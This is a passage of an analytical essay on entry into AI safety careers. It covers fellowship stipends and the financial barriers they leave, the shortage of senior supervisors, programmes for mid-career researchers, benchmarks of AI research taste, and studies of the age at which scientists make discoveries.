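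The renter could be much better off financially by keeping their job until the fellowship starts and studying in the evenings. If their wages covered their costs until then, the fellowship would leave them with £8,175, enough for almost 16 weeks of job search. But they would probably need longer to prepare and would have less time for the unpaid projects that help people get in.

### Who would have come without a stipend?

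In MATS's 2024 survey of early alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS says its alumni have often reported that they would have accepted less than they received, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. These answers suggest that MATS might have been able to cut the stipend without losing many good people.

The survey can't support that conclusion, because it only reached people who had taken part. Write *m* for the lowest monthly stipend on which a suitable person could afford to come. Everyone in the summer 2023 programme came for $4,800, so their *m* was at most $4,800. For that group, the survey question estimates

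P(*m* = 0 | *m* ≤ $4,800),

which is the share who would come for nothing among people who could come for $4,800. To find out whom the stipend kept out, MATS would need to know P(*m* > $4,800), the share of all suitable people who could not come for $4,800. Suppose that 100 people could have come at that rate, 30 of them for nothing. Another ten suitable people might have needed more money, or another 200, and the survey would have found 30% either way.

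The result is also weaker than it sounds for the alumni who answered. Only about 22 of the 72 respondents (30%) said they would have come unpaid. Alumni answered after the programme, when many knew it had helped their careers, whereas applicants have to decide without knowing that. A place without a stipend might also have been worth a lot of money, since one alumnus praised the housing and food that MATS provided. We can therefore infer little from the answers about an unpaid programme that leaves people to find their own housing in Berkeley.

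MATS could learn more about these barriers from people who turned down an offer or abandoned the application form. It also raised its stipend by 28%, from $5,000 a month for autumn 2026 to $6,400 for winter 2027. If the application forms for both rounds had asked about parents' education, MATS could have checked whether more people from less educated families applied after the increase, although other changes between the rounds could also have affected who applied.

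### Evidence from universities and science

Nobody has recorded the class backgrounds of AI safety researchers, so the best available evidence comes from the institutions many of them pass through. None of the studies below was specifically about AI safety.

Family income affects who gets into elite American colleges, even among students with the same test scores. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society’s Leaders*, linked tax records, test scores and admissions files, mainly for students who started college between 2010 and 2015. They studied the eight Ivy League colleges plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Applicants from the richest 1% of families, with incomes above $611,000, were 55% more likely to be admitted than middle-class applicants with the same scores. Of this advantage, 46% came from preferences for the children of alumni, 30% from stronger non-academic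 credentials such as extracurricular activities, and 24% from the recruitment of athletes.

At leading public universities, by contrast, students with the same scores had almost the same chance of admission whatever their parents earned, though rich students were still more likely to apply. Wealth therefore probably has more influence on whom a group can recruit at Harvard than at a good public university, although the study's averages may not hold for every college.

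Chetty and colleagues also found that the three factors behind the rich students' advantage did not predict greater success after college, while test scores and academic ratings did. This finding does not apply directly to AI safety fellowships, which give a lot of weight to research experience. Like an impressive list of extracurricular activities, research experience takes free time and often contacts to acquire, but it is much closer to the job, so it could still be a good predictor. The study also measured success by income, graduate school and employer, not by research quality.

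For *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (2022), Morgan and colleagues surveyed 7,204 tenure-track faculty in eight disciplines at American universities. They found that faculty were up to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a PhD, and that the rate nearly doubled at prestigious universities. Money can't fully explain this, because many academics are not rich. A parent with a doctorate can also explain how research careers work and which summer placements matter.

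Two studies of admission to research degrees are the most relevant to unpaid projects. One of them, Akabas's *Sociodemographic factors and research experience impact MD-PhD program acceptance*, analysed 15,156 applicants to American programmes that train doctors as scientists. Applicants with more educated or richer parents tended to have more research experiences. Applicants were more likely to get in if they had more research experience, and also if their family income was above $50,000. So a programme that rewards past research may favour richer applicants even if it doesn't ask about money.

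Organised programmes in which undergraduates do research under a mentor can also narrow the gap between richer and poorer applicants, according to *Mentored research experiences bridge the wealth gap in PhD admissions*, by David, Teplitskiy and colleagues. They used 175,702 applications for doctoral places at one American university. To measure wealth, they matched applicants' permanent addresses to property records and subtracted the remaining mortgage from the estimated value of each family's home. They then searched the applications for publications and mentored research programmes.

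This is encouraging for fellowships, with two caveats. Families who rent have no home equity to measure, so the method works poorly for many of the poorest applicants. Students who win a place on a mentored programme may also already be stronger than those who don't. If the conclusion holds for AI safety, it matters a great deal who can afford to do a mentored project.

### Ways to lower the cost

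Programmes have mostly responded by paying more. LASR Labs raised its stipend from £11,000 in summer 2026 to the current £15,000, a 36% increase for a programme of the same length. MATS pays fellows who get its extension $7,680 a month, which largely closes the gap after the fellowship for them. ERA offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more.

Higher stipends don't help with the £11,550 that the renter needs beforehand, but study grants can if they arrive before people give up their income. The *Roadmap* guide recommends that anyone thinking of leaving a job to move into AI safety apply to Coefficient Giving or BlueDot, which both offer career transition grants. Paying people to take application tests would also help. MATS says its Residency already pays some shortlisted candidates for this. Most fellowship applicants take their tests much earlier in the process and are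 unpaid.

Parents get the least help. The announcements for MATS, ERA and Astra mention no childcare or family allowance. MIT offers some graduate students with children a grant, and gives student families access to 15 days of back-up childcare. A fellowship with only a few parents could copy this fairly cheaply. But back-up care covers only emergencies, and a parent who moves to Berkeley for three months needs childcare every working day.

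Part-time formats help people who can't give up a salary. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 for three months and is normally full-time, but people who already do relevant work in Washington may be able to take it part-time at proportionally lower pay. That option only helps people already in or near the field. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are open to many more people, because participants can fit projects around a job anywhere in the world. For someone with rent to pay, an unpaid evening project may be easier than a paid fellowship that requires them to resign. Evening projects are much harder for people who have a second job or look after children at night.

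In summer 2026, ML4Good ran even shorter trials, free eight-day residential bootcamps that many employees could attend during their annual leave.

Funders of such trials argue that many people will discover that they don't like the work or aren't good at it, and that it is better to find out before paying for a full fellowship. MATS offers each fellow $43,200 in stipend and computing budget, not counting housing, food and staff. AI Safety Camp once planned to give $1,000 to each team member who said a stipend would help their work, so the same money would cover 43 people. The camp's organisers argued that even these small sums let young researchers concentrate on research without taking side jobs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor to AI safety projects, agreed to match donations to the camp's 2026 appeal, but the appeal's budget included no stipends for participants.

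The best-known figure in favour of cheap trials comes from an assessment that AI Safety Camp commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. The camp quoted a preliminary result in an earlier appeal for funds: $12,000 to $30,000 in funding for each new AI safety researcher. That would be very cheap, but it is an early estimate used to raise money, and it counts only what funders spend.

Participants' unpaid time could easily be worth more. Someone who works 10 hours a week for 12 weeks gives 120 hours, or $3,600 at $30 an hour. If one participant in ten became a researcher as a result, that would be $36,000 of unpaid work per new researcher. Paying all participants would raise the cost per new researcher to $48,000 to $66,000. If half needed the money and the programme paid only them, the cost would be $30,000 to $48,000, roughly what MATS offers a single fellow in stipend and computing budget.

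## Why senior researchers are scarce

Newcomers who can afford to enter AI safety still need experienced researchers to learn from. The field has few of them, partly because it has grown so fast that most people in it have had little time to become senior.

### What growth does to experience

Suppose that a field grows by a fraction *g* each year, and that a fraction *q* of its existing staff leave each year, however long they have been there. The share of its people who arrived within the past *t* years is then

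1 − ((1 − *q*) / (1 + *g*))ᵗ.

If the field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, about 49% of its people arrived within the past three years. If a tenth of existing staff leave each year and the field still grows by 25%, the figure rises to about 63%.

The best available growth rates come from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which fitted curves to the years 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. The analysis lists only one staff number per organisation, so it seems to count Anthropic's 2025 safety staff, for example, from the year the company was founded. That would hide growth inside organisations and make the rates too low. McAleese's headcounts of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of 40% a year, but some of that could reflect a more thorough search the second time.

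| Annual growth | Arrived within 3 years, if nobody leaves | Arrived within 3 years, if a tenth leave | 5 or more years in the field, if nobody leaves | 5 or more years in the field, if a tenth leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 44% | 59% | 39% | 23% |
| 25% | 49% | 63% | 33% | 19% |
| 30% | 54% | 67% | 27% | 16% |
| 40% | 64% | 73% | 19% | 11% |

Nobody seems to have measured how many people leave the field each year. If a tenth do, the share of researchers with at least two years in the field would be 52% with annual growth of 25%, and 41% with annual growth of 40%. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, about 40% of alignment researchers had been in the area that long, which fits the faster rate better, although the survey's form may have attracted unusually junior people.

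Growth alone would not cause a severe shortage. If the field grows by 25% a year and a tenth of its people leave each year, it has one person with at least five years' experience for every four with less. That would be manageable if all the experienced people supervised, but some don't want to or aren't good at it, and others are busy running organisations. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 founded an AI safety organisation. Founders can still supervise their staff, but they also have to raise money and hire.

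### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. A common problem at technical organisations was that each senior researcher could supervise only a few people well, so more money did not necessarily let the organisation hire more juniors. Employers therefore looked for people who needed little supervision and could contribute almost immediately. Newcomers mostly learn to work that way under someone senior, so those who most need supervised experience have trouble getting it.

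A bad hire uses up supervision that an organisation can't spare. Employers therefore relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone whose standards they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Employers disagreed about how long they needed to watch someone work. Some found a three-month fellowship too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research.

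Some large organisations could have supervised more people but had no approval for extra posts. Leading AI companies also have jobs building safety methods into products without making the products worse at other things. They fill these mostly from their own engineering staff, who already know the company's systems, so a fellow with a good research record may still not qualify.

The interviews are useful evidence about what employers believe, but they can't show how common each belief is, because Teichman wrote up general impressions and did not count answers. MATS chose the organisations, and most were technical, so the conclusions about governance are based on fewer interviews. Rejected applicants might have described the problem differently, for example as employers' unwillingness to train anyone.

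MATS stands to benefit from the finding that fellowships are a crucial route to a job. It has less reason to exaggerate how hard it is for juniors to find supervisors, since it trains many of those juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that research by BlueDot also found a need for more senior people, but warns that much of the published evidence on hiring comes from a few sources, particularly MATS and Ryan Kidd. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up.

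### How many people can the field supervise?

A rough calculation can show whether the field has enough supervisors for the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows who will probably finish in 2026. It assumes that the number of staff has grown by 25%, from 1,100 in 2025 to 1,375, that only people with five or more years in the field supervise, that each can supervise three people at a time, and that all staff with less than two years in the field need a supervisor. If 2,250 fellows also need a supervisor for 12 weeks each, spread evenly over the year, about 520 fellows need one at any time.

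The table gives the results, rounded to the nearest five.

| Assumption | Supervisors | Places | People who need one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth leave each year, and all experienced staff supervise | 265 | 795 | 1,180 | 385 too few |
| Nobody leaves, and all experienced staff supervise | 450 | 1,350 | 1,015 | 335 to spare |
| Nobody leaves, and half of experienced staff supervise | 225 | 675 | 1,015 | 340 too few |

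The result depends heavily on how many people stay and how many of them supervise. If a tenth leave and only half of the rest supervise, the field is about 780 places short. The five-year threshold is also a guess. Many fellowships are part-time and need less supervision, and academics outside the headcount mentor some fellows.

Supervisors could also take more people each. If they took five instead of three, the first row would have 1,325 places, more than enough. Research managers could take on some of the work, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls them particularly hard to find, even though a good research manager does not have to be a great researcher.

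Better training for managers might help too. New managers in the field typically get no training and learn by trial and error. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and is testing a series of workshops for them (*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, 2026). His project is part of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme run by Kairos and Constellation for people who want to do organisational work.

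Even with enough mentors, there may not be enough jobs. If the field grew by 25% again and a tenth of staff left, it would have about 480 openings over the following year, roughly 345 from growth and 135 from departures. Even if recent fellows filled every opening, only 21% of the 2,250 would get a job, far below the 75% that MATS reports for its own alumni. MATS's prestige and people who do two fellowships may explain part of the gap. The headcount could also miss many employers, or the field could now be growing much faster than 25% a year.

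### Why experienced outsiders don't fill the gap

The formula counts years in AI safety, so a physics professor who joined last year is a newcomer, even after decades of supervising students. Hiring such people could ease the shortage much faster than waiting for today's fellows to gain experience. Some are clearly interested, but they have to give up more than a student does to move into AI safety.

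An engineer earning $350,000 a year would make about $81,000 in 12 weeks. MATS pays $19,200 for the same period, so the engineer would give up roughly $62,000 before tax, minus the value of the free housing. They might also have to resign to take part, with no guarantee of a job afterwards. A recent graduate without a well-paid job would give up far less.

People with an established reputation also have more status to lose. A professor who runs a laboratory might have to work under a much younger mentor on an unfamiliar subject, and colleagues may question the change. The organisers of Lateral Workshop, another Generator Residency project, list financial risk, reputational risk and having few contacts in the field as barriers for experienced professionals.

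Many AI safety jobs are concentrated in a few cities. Most full-time research roles at Anthropic require people to move to San Francisco, and governance work is often based in Washington or Brussels. Moving is harder for someone whose partner has a job or whose children are at school.

Experience in another field may count for little in an application. For example, MATS penalizes distant research, which may help it find people who can start quickly but disadvantages senior scientists who could learn the subject in a few months and then supervise others. These scientists are also less likely to know anyone whose recommendation AI safety employers trust.

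Employers often want people who are already committed to reducing the risks from advanced AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that employers filling senior operations jobs mostly have to choose between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the organisation's mission. The preference for committed people is easier to defend when hiring research leads than accountants, because research leads make many decisions that nobody else can easily check, and one who doesn't care about the goal might drift towards whatever is easiest to publish. But outsiders can share the goal without knowing the field's vocabulary or anyone who can vouch for them, and an employer could mistake this for a lack of commitment.

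Kairos is building a directory called Talent Commons, where programmes can share information about applicants and participants who consent. This should help people whom a fellowship narrowly rejected, but not experienced engineers who have never applied to one.

There seems to be no survey of experienced people who considered AI safety and decided against it, so nobody knows which of these barriers matters most.

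### Programmes for people in mid-career

Anthropic's Residency is the most expensive attempt to remove the financial barrier (Anthropic, 2026). It is for people such as professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers, and does not require a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A six-month placement pays at least $175,000, about as much as nine MATS stipends. Residents can work remotely, especially on shorter placements, and have time set aside for study.

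Anthropic argues that many of today's senior researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. It also expects the ability to frame a research agenda to matter more as models improve, and thinks senior people from quantitative fields often already have that ability. As evidence that newcomers can contribute quickly, it cites its Fellows Program, which did not specifically target established leaders.

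The Residency initially adds to the demand for supervision, because each resident gets an Anthropic mentor and works on a problem that Anthropic researchers have outlined. The program will ease the shortage only if enough residents stay in the field and later supervise others. Applications closed on 22 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

M3, a project from the summer 2026 Generator Residency, seems to be trying to operate without mentors. Larkin lists it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, while *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* calls it a "mentorless matching platform for AI security". If experienced security engineers can work on useful problems without a mentor, M3 could grow without taking supervisors away from juniors. Security is a sensible field to try this in because many of the skills carry over from ordinary companies. M3 does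 not appear to have published results.

Like M3, the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* recruits from cybersecurity, but it provides expert advisers. Experienced professionals work in small research teams for four months, mostly remotely, so they don't have to move. If the two programmes attract similar people, comparing how many stay in AI safety after each could show how much the advisers help.

Anthropic is also recruiting experts from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law as *Conceptual Reasoning Fellows*, a four-month role that pays $100,000 to $167,000. The role is not reserved for senior people, since candidates can still be finishing a PhD. Much of the work is testing and improving how well Claude reasons in the fellow's discipline, and only some of that will be AI safety research.

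Other schemes help people decide whether to move into AI safety. Lateral Workshop brought experienced professionals to Berkeley for three days in September 2026. It paid their costs, introduced them to people in the field, told them about grants for career changers and promised further support. Successif and High Impact Professionals give experienced people career advice. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field still lacks anything for experienced people that works at the scale of university groups.

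None of these programmes seems to have published how many senior people it brought into AI safety who would not otherwise have joined. A count of former participants would help, but it would be more useful to know how many of them were supervising someone a year or two later.

### Do AI tools make experience more valuable?

Several of the people Teichman interviewed thought AI was making senior staff more valuable. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents starting to build whole features. Experienced engineers could spot and correct an agent's bad designs. Junior engineers more often accepted the agent's work, and someone then had to rewrite the code.

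Organisations most wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. They also expected research taste to matter more, since someone has to decide what AI agents should work on.

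These forecasts date from late 2025, just before AI models began to improve much faster at one part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

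Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. They compared how much computing time a model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

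This is strong evidence that experience no longer guarantees an advantage in designing experiments when the problem is fixed and the score is clear. It is weaker evidence about the engineers in Teichman's interviews, because the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An experienced researcher working with Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone. *TasteVal* also did not compare experts with beginners, so it can't show whether AI tools widen or narrow the gap between them.

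The models still had weaknesses that an experienced supervisor might catch. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The 0.54 figure is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. But AI safety researchers often have no reliable score either.

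None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models' lack of novelty is therefore a weak argument for human researchers.

The biggest omission is the choice of problem, which *TasteVal* fixed in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing it. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model and discussed their disagreements, and the study kept 92 pairs with a clear preference. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agreed 77% of the time.

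The lead over the models suggests that experienced researchers still had useful judgment about what to work on in August 2026. However, researchers can agree with each other and still be wrong, especially if they share blind spots. The test was also small, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each model, and newer models have come out since.

The interviewees were therefore probably right that judgment would matter more than running experiments, but they treated research taste too broadly, as one skill that AI would leave to people. AI is already very good at choosing the next experiment, while the evidence suggests that experienced people are still better at choosing the research question. Employers have less reason to pay junior researchers to choose experiments, yet juniors have traditionally developed their judgment partly by running experiments and seeing which ones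 fail. If those jobs disappear before AI can also set good research agendas, fewer people in the field will learn to set them. Fellowships could have juniors choose between research questions, write down what they expect to find and then direct AI agents to run the experiments, with a senior researcher reviewing the choices.

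## Whether young scientists make the important discoveries

A shortage of experienced researchers would matter less if young people made most of the important discoveries. Many eminent scientists have thought they do. The mathematician G. H. Hardy called mathematics "a young man's game", a claim that Nintil's *Age and science* examines. The physicist Max Planck believed that new theories win when their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. Young people might make most of the important discoveries in AI safety, since the field is new and many of its researchers are young.

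The evidence comes from other sciences, mainly physics and biomedicine, and supports a narrower claim than Hardy's. Young scientists take up new ideas faster, and they have done especially well when much of what older scientists knew stopped being useful.

### Nobel laureates

*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) used biographies and histories to work out how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prizewinning work. The table gives the mean ages.

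| Field | Whole period | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The figures for recent work have margins of error of five or six years, but the rise is too large to be due to chance. People under 30 did about a fifth of the prizewinning work before 1905 and almost none by the end of the century.

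Physics in the 1920s and 1930s was the exception. Jones and Weinberg estimate that the share of prizewinning physics done by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share done by age 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. Physicists were building quantum mechanics at the time. Werner Heisenberg developed his version at 23, Wolfgang Pauli did prizewinning work at 25, and Paul Dirac did his at 26. Chemistry and medicine had no such surge.

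The rise and fall of theory in physics partly explains why prizewinners got younger and then older again. On average, theorists were 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they did their prizewinning work, and the share of prizewinning physics that was theoretical peaked at 46% in 1933. But the same age pattern appears among theorists alone and among experimenters alone, so something else must have changed too.

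The other likely reason is what economists call the burden of knowledge. As a science accumulates results, each generation has to study longer before it can add to them. The burden can also shrink if a new theory makes old knowledge less useful. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, but this did not hold him back. Jones and Weinberg found that around 1935, the most-cited physics papers relied on unusually recent work. Established physicists also began citing newer papers, so newcomers did not cause the whole shift.

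Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that great inventors, like Nobel laureates, have come to make their major contributions at older ages. They have become less productive when young without becoming more productive after middle age, so the creative part of a career has become shorter.

Longer training probably explains only some of this. In the Nobel data, scientists who finished their doctorates one year later made their great achievement only 0.3 years later on average. Finishing five years later would therefore predict an achievement about a year and a half later, but the mean age in physics rose by 13 years. However, age at graduation does not measure the learning scientists do after their doctorates.

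Early peaks also occurred outside the quantum revolution. *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, estimates that many of them peaked well before 30.

### What a list of prizewinners leaves out

A list of laureates gives the ages of people who succeeded. To find out whether youth helps, one also needs to know how many people of each age were trying. This matters a great deal in AI safety, where a majority of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30. Suppose that 55% of researchers are under 30 and that they make half of the important discoveries. That would look like a triumph for youth, but the average researcher under 30 would be making

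(0.50 / 0.55) / (0.50 / 0.45) ≈ 0.82

times as many discoveries as the average older one. Jones and Weinberg checked for this problem and found that changes in the ages of scientists did not explain their results. Anyone who points to a brilliant alignment paper by a 25-year-old would need to make the same check.

Prizes also favour early work because they take a long time to arrive. According to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, physics laureates waited an average of 17.7 years. The Nobel committees don't choose people who have died, so someone who makes a discovery at 35 is much more likely to receive a prize for it than someone who makes one at 70. Lists of laureates also leave out the young scientists whose bold ideas were wrong.

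### How output can look like a gift of youth

Citations allow a broader test. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues looked at when physicists who had published for at least 20 years produced their most cited paper. Most had published it in the first 20 years of their careers, which seems to support the idea that young scientists make the important discoveries.

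They then randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, leaving the publication dates unchanged. The most cited papers still fell mostly in the first 20 years, in almost exactly the same pattern. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he ever published, and John Fenn won one for a paper he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

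If each of a scientist's *N* papers is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best one falls in a period with *n* papers is *n*/*N*. A scientist who writes 30 papers in the first ten years and 20 in the next 20 years therefore has a 60% chance of writing the best one in the first decade, even though the early papers are no better than the late ones. A biographer might attribute this to youthful genius when the scientist was just writing more papers at that age.

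In this sample, though, yearly output usually rose with experience, and it almost tripled among the most highly cited physicists. The late drop in top papers came partly from the choice of sample, because some careers lasted only a little over 20 years and people who had stopped publishing couldn't write their best paper later. The ages at which people make discoveries depend on how much they publish and how long they stay in science, as well as on how good their work is.

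When scientists stop publishing, their absence can also hide a decline among those who remain. In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that quality fell throughout the career once they accounted for who had left. Bruce Weinberg, who worked on the research, explains in Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* that the least innovative scientists tend to stop publishing early. If half of a group of young scientists average 20 citations per paper and the other half average 10, the group averages 15. If the weaker half then leaves and the stronger half slips from 20 to 15 over twenty years, the average among those still publishing is 15 at both points, despite the decline in their work.

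That is hard to reconcile with Sinatra and colleagues' result, because they compared each physicist's papers with the same person's other papers. For about 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, early and late work differed by no more than chance would predict. The two fields may differ, or physicists whose work declined may have quit before 20 years and never entered the sample. So it remains unclear whether a typical scientist's papers get worse with age, and a field that plans its recruitment around such a decline risks relying on a pattern that doesn't exist.

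The timing of important work within a career may not be completely random either. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that the three most cited papers of Nobel laureates fall closer together than chance would predict, and *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant level of ability can't explain how impact changes within a career. But this clustering doesn't by itself show that scientists do their best work at a particular age.

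### Who takes up new ideas

Young scientists could still be quicker to try new ideas, even if their papers are no better on average. Packalen and Bhattacharya tested this on 20 million biomedical papers in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019). They listed every phrase of up to three words in each title and abstract, found when it first appeared and counted how often people used it later. The most popular was "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA. They classed papers that used popular phrases early as innovative.

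Scientists were significantly more likely to use new ideas in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers than later, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015) notes that the very newest researchers were an exception.

The method measures willingness to adopt new ideas, including other people's. It counts only ideas that later became popular, so researchers who tried unsuccessful ones would not look innovative. The physicist Paul Ginsparg also told Nature News that established researchers might fit new ideas into existing methods and mention them deeper in the paper, where a search of titles and abstracts would miss them. The result is still useful for AI safety, where researchers may have to learn new techniques whenever developers change how they build models.

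The age of the papers scientists cite shows a similar but smaller effect. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed about 1.1 million researchers who had published for at least 20 years. The average age of the papers they cited rose from about eight years at the start of a career to 12 years after four decades, or roughly a month per year. The rise was slower among people who had younger co-authors, moved to a new institution or changed topic. Fields with a larger share of long-serving researchers also took up new topics more slowly.

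Citing old papers does not show that a scientist rejects new ones. Cui and colleagues' evidence that older scientists resist new ideas is that they are more likely to criticise papers by younger scientists. But the study's software for classifying citations counted any comparison between two pieces of work as criticism, including a machine-learning researcher's comparison of a new method with last year's best one.

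### The dispute over disruption

The same three researchers, with Yiling Lin, published a larger analysis, of 12.5 million scientists, in *Science* in May 2026. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that as careers went on, papers became more novel, making new links between existing work, but less disruptive, replacing it less often. Two of the researchers describe this result differently. Lingfei Wu told Pittwire (2026) that ageing people "are just creative differently", while James Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas" and fight them. Wu's description fits the evidence better.

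How much the result matters depends on the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Write *a* for the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *b* for those that cite both the paper and its references, and *c* for those that cite only its references. The index is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it and none of them cite its references. But a paper cited only three times can score 0.33, if two of the citing papers cite none of its references, the third cites at least one, and no other paper cites them.

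*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) gives this example and then ranks countries using the *Science* team's own data. Iraq comes first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero, and Nigeria second, with 56%. China has only 26.9%, although its scientists have careers about as short as those in Iraq and Nigeria. This ranking suggests that the index is picking up something other than scientific breakthroughs, such as a habit of citing local work instead of international work.

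They also reject the *Science* team's claim that the end of mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994 made American scientists cite older literature. The average age of references had been rising for decades in both the United States and Britain, and it did not visibly jump after 1994.

These objections to the index are serious, but they don't eliminate the age difference. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) repeats the comparison with four citation measures, all of which fall with career age. It concludes that disruption scores may mostly reflect how general a paper is, rather than whether it starts a new line of research. Younger scientists seem to write a different kind of paper, but it is unclear whether that kind is more important.

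In the study closest to AI safety, *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers*, Li, Livan and Righi (2025) identified the most disruptive paper by each of 27,641 computer scientists and 34,526 physicists with long careers. When they compared each paper with others from the same year, computer scientists peaked later than chance would predict, and the result for physicists was inconclusive. Without this adjustment, both groups peaked earlier than chance would predict, but disruption scores have fallen over time across science, so anyone's early papers tend to score higher just because they are older.

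They also found that people reached a higher peak after a long period of focus in which they published little. If that applies to AI safety, a string of 12-week fellowships, each expected to end in a paper, is a poor way to produce disruptive work.

### When a leading scientist dies

Planck's remark about funerals is hard to test directly, because old scientists differ from young ones in many ways. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists as a natural experiment. These scientists died while still active, at an average age of 61. The paper compares the 3,076 subfields they had worked in with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

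After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The extra papers drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep them out.

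Azoulay and colleagues compared outsiders with insiders, though people often cite their study as evidence that young scientists make the important discoveries. The outsiders mostly came from other fields, and a 50-year-old from a neighbouring subject would count as one. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a scientific revolution.

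In the long run, a young workforce might even make it harder for newcomers to challenge a field's leading figures. A field whose leading figures are 60 will probably get new ones within a decade or so, but if today's most influential alignment researchers are around 30, they could discourage challengers until the 2060s.

Older scientists can also help ideas spread. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, studied how biomedical researchers adopt each other's ideas. Those close to an innovator in the research network adopted young innovators' ideas most, but those further away were more likely to adopt ideas from mid-career innovators. AI safety researchers need engineers and officials outside their circle to use their results, so having few mid-career people could be a disadvantage for the field.

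### Does a new field favour the young?

The best argument for a young workforce is that a new field has a smaller burden of knowledge. There is less to know, so older researchers' experience gives them less of an advantage and learning speed matters more. *Invention and the Life Course* (Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, 2021) draws on psychological research finding that people gain experience-based knowledge as they age but process new information more slowly. If AI safety resembles quantum physics in 1925, a 24-year-old has a good chance of making a major contribution.

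The comparison works in some ways. Much of the field's most-used knowledge is recent, because it concerns language models that did not exist ten years ago. Cui and colleagues found that computer scientists in general cite newer literature than researchers in any other subject they examined. References in computer science are about seven years old on average, compared with almost 13 in mathematics.

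But the young quantum physicists joined an old and well-organised science. Experimenters had precise measurements that the old theory could not explain, so physicists could soon tell whether a new theory worked. Heisenberg also had experienced colleagues such as Max Born, then 42, who recognised that Heisenberg's calculations were matrix algebra and helped turn them into a full theory. Alignment researchers have fewer agreed tests and fewer experienced colleagues.

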